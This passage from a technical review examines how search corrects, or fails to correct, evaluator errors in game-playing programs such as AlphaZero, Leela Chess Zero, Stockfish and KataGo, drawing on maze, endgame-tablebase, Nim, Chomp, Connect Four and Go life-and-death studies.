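An evaluator can also become wrong when its environment changes after training. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8-by-8 maze with two walls, each with a gap near one end. They then moved one or both gaps and tested the agents without retraining them.

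An agent earned 0.95^t for reaching the goal after t steps, and nothing if it took more than 100. The network still gave high values to squares beside a gap that was now closed. In the search, an agent that walks into the wall stays where it is, and each wasted step lowers the value of that line by only 5%. The value halves only after 14 such steps, so an agent can spend most of its search walking into the wall.

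Tamassia and Böhmer left the network unchanged and made three changes to the search. They removed the exploration bonus so that the search followed its best line much deeper, kept the relevant part of the search tree after each real step, and blocked any move that returned to a square already visited in the same line. They call the result Extra-Deep Planning.

Each result is an average of 100 runs per setting, using ten trained networks. The new search was near-optimal in every maze, even with small searches. Standard AlphaZero did badly when both gaps had moved, and larger searches hardly helped. Blocking repeated squares mattered most, since performance fell almost to zero without it. In one position, a 512-node search without this rule failed to get past the wall, although it was eight times as large as the searches used in training.

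These results don't transfer directly to chess or Go. A maze has no opponent, and removing the exploration bonus in a two-player game would make the search more likely to miss an unexpected refutation. Blocking repetitions would also do little in a fortress where the pieces can reach hundreds of different arrangements. But the search fails in the same way in the maze and the fortress. It keeps returning to states that the evaluator overrates and gains very little information from each visit.

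A program can instead retrain its network while it searches. Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues tried this in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) with programs that prove the result of a game under perfect play. Such a proof must answer every move by the losing side, including very bad ones that self-play rarely produces, so the network often has to judge unfamiliar positions. On a set of problems in a small-board variant of Go, retraining during the search cut the computing time to less than a quarter of what it took without retraining. Retraining can change the evaluator far more than a table of corrections can, but it still depends on what the program has discovered so far.

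### Why self-play tests give rare positions little weight

A correction that helps in one position can hurt in another. Suppose Stockfish learns from a fortress to lower its scores for a certain pawn structure. If a different bishop would break through the same pawns, the correction also makes that winning position look worse. A higher limit on the size of corrections would allow larger ones in real fortresses but would make these mistakes more serious.

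Stockfish's developers settle such trade-offs by playing the new version against the old one. The table shows results at the longer time controls, with approximate Elo gains calculated from the scores. In *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, FauziAkram (2025) made the size of an update depend on whether the evaluator's score was too high or too low. In *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, anematode (2025) let parallel search threads share their corrections, so that one thread can correct for an error that another has found.

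| Change | Games | Wins | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correction history | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 1.6 |
| More groupings | 10,626 | 2,826 | 2,560 | 8.7 |
| Update depends on direction of error | 243,234 | 62,765 | 62,029 | 1.1 |
| Sharing among 64 threads | 15,504 | 4,045 | 3,826 | 4.9 |
| Stalemate fix | 401,556 | 101,612 | 101,776 | −0.1 |

The tests stop once the result is clear enough, so the short ones may overstate the gain. Even so, correction history has clearly made Stockfish stronger in ordinary games. The developers can tune it in great detail because it affects almost every search.

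A fix for fortresses would be much harder to measure. If it gained half a point in one game out of 10,000, it would be worth about 0.035 Elo. An early test of the stalemate fix estimated its gain at 0.04 Elo after 24,416 games, with a margin of error of 2.0 Elo. Reducing that margin to 0.035 Elo would take about 80 million games.

A shared evaluator is a problem in testing as well as in training. An opponent that misjudges fortresses is unlikely to aim for one, so a fix improves test results less than it would against an opponent that evaluates fortresses better.

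The developers can still accept a change that doesn't measurably improve results. They adopted the stalemate fix after a test designed only to show that it did not make Stockfish significantly weaker. They can fix a blind spot this way if somebody has identified it and the fix doesn't significantly weaken the engine, but they would have had no reason to look for it from the self-play results.

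## Tests against positions whose true value is known

Exact results are known for certain positions and small games, so researchers can count a program's errors directly and see how many of them disappear when it searches. The Go experiments above needed an adversary to find KataGo's errors, and some of the chess studies used deep Stockfish searches in place of exact results.

### Endgame tablebases

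A tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every legal chess position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a program lists all the positions, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. A position is a win if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. When the program finds no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

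In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to check Leela's moves in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They tested all 20.7 million positions in which the choice of move could change the result, leaving out mirror images. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

The study compared Leela's best network of that generation with an early version that had barely begun training. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest policy prior. The table shows the combined results for all nine endgames.

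| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) | 91.7% |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) | 98.5% |

Search removed a larger share of the strong network's mistakes, probably because a better network also guides the search better. The test covers only the choice of move, not the estimated value.

Haque and colleagues also ran the strong network with 800 and 1,600 visits. This table shows its mistakes per million positions in three of the endgames.

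| Endgame and true result | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen, win | 2,960 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Queen against queen, draw | 274 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Queen against rook, win | 1,530 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Queen against rook, draw | 20,100 | 293 | 141 | 12 |
| Pawn against pawn, win | 4,390 | 102 | 33 | 15 |
| Pawn against pawn, draw | 4,450 | 62 | 15 | 3 |

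More search nearly always helped. The exception, drawn positions with a queen on each side, involves fewer than ten mistakes at each search setting.

The remaining mistakes were in positions with a long distance to resolution. For won positions, Haque and colleagues measured this distance as the number of plies to checkmate, and for drawn positions they used the longest mate that a losing move would allow. In queen against rook, 400 visits corrected every mistake at short distances, however poor the policy prior was. Some mistakes remained at longer distances, but they did not become steadily more common with distance.

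Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances that few positions share. This fits the idea that it learns less about rare positions, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each distance occurred in the training data.

### When search made Leela's choice worse

In one example, each side has a king and a pawn. Leela's policy prior gave 35.6% to a pawn move that wins and 34.8% to a king move that only draws, but its evaluator scored the position after the king move higher. Leela therefore chose the pawn move without search but switched to the king move when it searched with up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits the search reached the win, and from 2,700 visits on Leela chose the pawn move again.

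In another position, White has a pawn one step from promotion and must move the king out of check. The policy prior and the evaluator both ranked a drawing king move above the two winning moves, with a score of 0.91 against 0.85 for the better winning move. Leela changed its choice only after about 12,000 visits. If Haque and colleagues had stopped at 1,600, they could have mistaken this for an error that search cannot correct.

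Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the study to five pieces. According to Husna and Müller, it found some difficult five-piece endgames that were far beyond the ability of even the strongest network with deep search. The near-perfect results with three and four pieces therefore don't carry over to all larger endgames.

### Leela and Stockfish in 2023

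*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on about 18 million positions. These included every position in selected three- and four-piece endgames and a 1% sample from six five-piece endgames. The table shows how often each engine made a mistake without search.

| Endgame and true result | Stockfish 15.1 | Leela 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook, win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
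| Queen against rook, draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| All wins | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All draws | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Sadmine and colleagues matched the engines at 2,850 Elo, which is far below Stockfish's full strength. Stockfish also has no policy prior, so testing without search removes more of its strength than it does for the other engine. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which engine played endgames better in 2023, and even weaker evidence of which plays them better today.

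They then let both engines search up to 400 nodes on four sets of positions where the engines had differed clearly. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, although Leela stayed ahead.

Sadmine and colleagues also looked for patterns in the mistakes. In winning positions with queen and rook against pawn, White was already attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it got right. By these figures, Stockfish went wrong about five times as often when the pawn was under attack. This is strange, because a human player would usually take the pawn. In rook against pawn, by contrast, both engines made fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues do not report whether search removed either pattern.

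### Go endgames that a solver can work out

The two puzzles described earlier that KataGo got wrong come from a larger test by Husna and Müller. They used Go endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. An exact solver works out how much a move is worth in each area separately, then combines the results to find the winning moves. The hardest set is 22 published puzzles in which White can win by half a point.

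A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58.2% of these puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits, so search removed a little over a third of the mistakes. On 126 easier positions, which usually had several winning moves, the success rate rose from 94.3% to 98.3%.

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. A much weaker network improved steadily on the hard puzzles but reached only about 60%. There was one easier position that neither network solved at any setting.

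KataGo's mistakes often involved long corridors of empty points, where several moves have nearly the same value. It tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less. The half-point margin makes the puzzles unusually demanding, since an error that small rarely decides an ordinary game.

### Nim and its parity rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation identifies the winner under perfect play. Each heap's size can be written as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). If each power appears in the sums for an even number of heaps, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making all these counts even on each turn.

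Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the counts are odd. The only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine and leaves two, which makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4. Taking eight instead loses, because the opponent can remove the heap of three, leaving two heaps of one and two heaps of five, and then copy every move in the matching heap.

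The winner of a Nim position depends on parity, meaning whether certain counts are odd or even. A single counter can change the result, and someone who sees all the heaps but one usually cannot tell who is winning. In chess and Go, part of the board usually gives a useful hint about the whole, and a network can improve by learning such hints one at a time, but Nim offers very few of them.

### How AlphaZero's method fared in Nim

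In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The programs used an LSTM network, which reads its input in sequence, and 50 to 100 search visits per move.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Evaluator's accuracy in telling wins from losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
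| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the evaluator did no better than chance, and the policy prior was barely better than chance at picking the best move. The program's Elo rating against its earlier versions still rose for most of the training. Self-play ratings can therefore improve while the evaluator learns almost nothing about positions in general.

Zhou and Riis also ran searches of up to about four million visits on individual positions, including the five-heap position in the table above. The network gave a prior of 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight counters, and at most 0.2% to the winning move. Judging by its share of the search, the winning move received one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of the four million.

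The evaluator correctly scored the favoured move as losing, but it must have misjudged the position after the winning move. A good score on the first visit would have led the search to make more visits there right away. At most 2,880 positions can arise from this position, so a program that worked out every one would have solved it almost immediately.

In a six-heap position, search did correct the error. The only winning move received three of the first 1,024 visits, but 53.7% of the first 65,536 and 99.1% of the first four million. The move the network ranked highest had a prior of only 47.4%, which left more prior probability for the other moves.

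At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave every move nearly the same prior and scored every resulting position as about even. After four million visits, two of the winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of them. An even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

### Whether parity is the cause

In the first of two further experiments on the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that store a separate value and policy for every position. The tables' policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, so much of the problem comes from the network's difficulty in generalising. But the tables were right only about 80% of the time, which suggests that the training also caused errors.

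In a modified version of the game, each player has separate heaps, so a player wins by having more counters and taking them one at a time. Parity no longer matters, and the same kind of network learned the right strategy within ten rounds of training.

This is good evidence that parity makes Nim hard for this network, but it doesn't prove that every network would fail. Zhou and Riis used one small architecture that treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, and they acknowledge that another design might suit the game better.

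Another test used a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy prior put 50.4% on a losing pawn move and 20.7% on the winning one, but its evaluator scored the winning move correctly and the search switched to it within three nodes. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five after more than a million nodes. The first move of the mate had a prior of 16.5%, so a low prior on that move can't fully explain the miss.

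### Chomp and Connect Four

Chomp is played on a rectangular grid. A player chooses a square and removes it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. As in Nim, both players have the same moves, and every position is equivalent to a Nim heap of some size. A position equivalent to an empty heap is lost for the player to move.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers for Chomp and Connect Four. On square Chomp boards, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then answering each move in one with the matching move in the other. AlphaZero did this in the games Kong and colleagues examined on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards. Adding one column to either board removes the symmetry, and on these wider boards AlphaZero failed on the first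 move in all 60 test games.

They next added an auxiliary training signal that rewarded the network for giving a high prior to the moves the solver marked as best. The network still learned from search and from game results, and the search itself did not change. The table shows how often each program chose one of the solver's best moves, first in its own games and then in positions reached by random play.

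| Game | AlphaZero, own games | With signal, own games | AlphaZero, random positions | With signal, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

On the larger Chomp board, the improved program played all 60 of its own games perfectly but still made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions. In Connect Four, neither version played a perfect game. The Connect Four solver also counts a slower win or a faster loss as a mistake, so some of the mistakes did not change the result.

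Giving the network the last three positions instead of one did not help in Chomp, although Riis had proposed this as a remedy for Nim.

The signal works only for positions that a solver has already solved, so it can't uncover an unknown blind spot. Kong and colleagues also trained each Chomp program on just 7,000 games and did not vary the amount of search. Longer training or deeper search might have corrected some of the mistakes without the solver.

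Players' mistakes during self-play are one source of error in AlphaZero's evaluator. In Connect Four, the player to move won 14.4% of the positions that were theoretically lost, because the opponent made a mistake. The evaluator then learned from a win in a position it should have scored as a loss.

### More accurate values at the same search budget

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) avoided these labels. Their program looks one ply ahead, takes the best score its network gives, and trains the network to predict that score. The final result enters only at the end of the game and spreads to earlier positions through training. In Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board, this produced more accurate values than AlphaZero's method.

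Boige and colleagues then put the new evaluator into AlphaZero's search and kept the old policy prior. Against a perfect opponent, the program spoiled fewer games at every search budget they tried. They also ran plain minimax searches with each evaluator. Deeper search helped both, but the more accurate evaluator still did much better.

Search and a better evaluator therefore both helped, but within the range tested, extra search did not make up for a less accurate evaluator. The two games are small, and Boige and colleagues measured the average error over many positions rather than the error in any particular class of positions.

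### A rare pattern in Go life-and-death problems

In a life-and-death problem, the task is to determine whether a group of Go stones can avoid capture. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied programs that combine an AlphaZero-style network with a search for a proof. The search ends when a group is captured or becomes so safe that the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves.

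Some problems depend on *ishinoshita*, Japanese for "under the stones". A player lets the opponent capture some stones, then plays on the points those stones occupied and captures the opponent's stones in return. The network scored several such positions at almost the opposite of their true value. In one problem where Black could live, it scored the position after one of the solution's moves at 0.99 for White, and the next position at −0.61 for Black.

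In another problem White could live, but the network scored the position 0.99 for Black after White's correct first move. Search eventually lowered that score to −0.95. The policy prior had ranked the move second, so it directed some of the search to that move even though the evaluator was wrong. Shih and colleagues suspect that the pattern is too rare in the training data for the network to have learned it.

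The faster of the two solvers shares proofs between positions. When it proves that a group lives, it records the part of the board on which the proof depends. The group also lives in any later position with the same stones in that area, regardless of the rest of the board. KataGo's bias correction also transfers information between similar positions, but that information is only an estimate.

| Problem | Nodes without sharing | Nodes with sharing | Speed-up |
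|---|---|---|---|
| Black lives through two *ishinoshita* patterns | 522,342 | 46,557 | 11.2 times |
| White sacrifices three stones in the corner | 251,137 | 22,992 | 10.9 times |
| Black lives through a corner *ishinoshita* | 373,086 | 12,566 | 29.7 times |

In the last problem, the solver without sharing spent about 300,000 visits on a slower way to live. The faster solver also tried this move first, but reused the patterns it proved there to solve the problem by a shorter route.

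Shih and colleagues chose these examples from 83 problems that both solvers had solved, so the examples can't show how often search corrects this error. The faster solver failed to finish 23 of the full 106 problems within five minutes.

### How an average can hide a whole class

Search could fail on every position in a rare class without noticeably changing the overall error rate. If the class made up one in 100,000 positions, those failures would add only 0.001 percentage points. Leela's 714 remaining mistakes among 20.7 million positions could include every position in a class of about 200. Researchers can use exact answers to find such a class only if they group the mistakes by a shared feature, as Sadmine and colleagues did with attacked pawns, and then repeat the test with more search.

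Endgames with three or four pieces also can't contain the locked pawn chains of a typical fortress. The high success rates in these endgames show that search corrects most ordinary mistakes in move choice when the result is fairly close, but they give little reason to expect the same for fortresses or cyclic groups.

The Nim and Go life-and-death tests both involve errors shared by a whole class of positions, but their results differ. The Nim search failed after four million visits in a position with at most 2,880 possible continuations, while the Go solver overcame a badly wrong evaluation in 46,557 nodes, so the number of positions does not explain the difference. The Nim program averaged the network's scores and gave almost all its visits to other moves. The Go solver could replace a wrong score with a proof and reuse that proof wherever the same pattern appeared.
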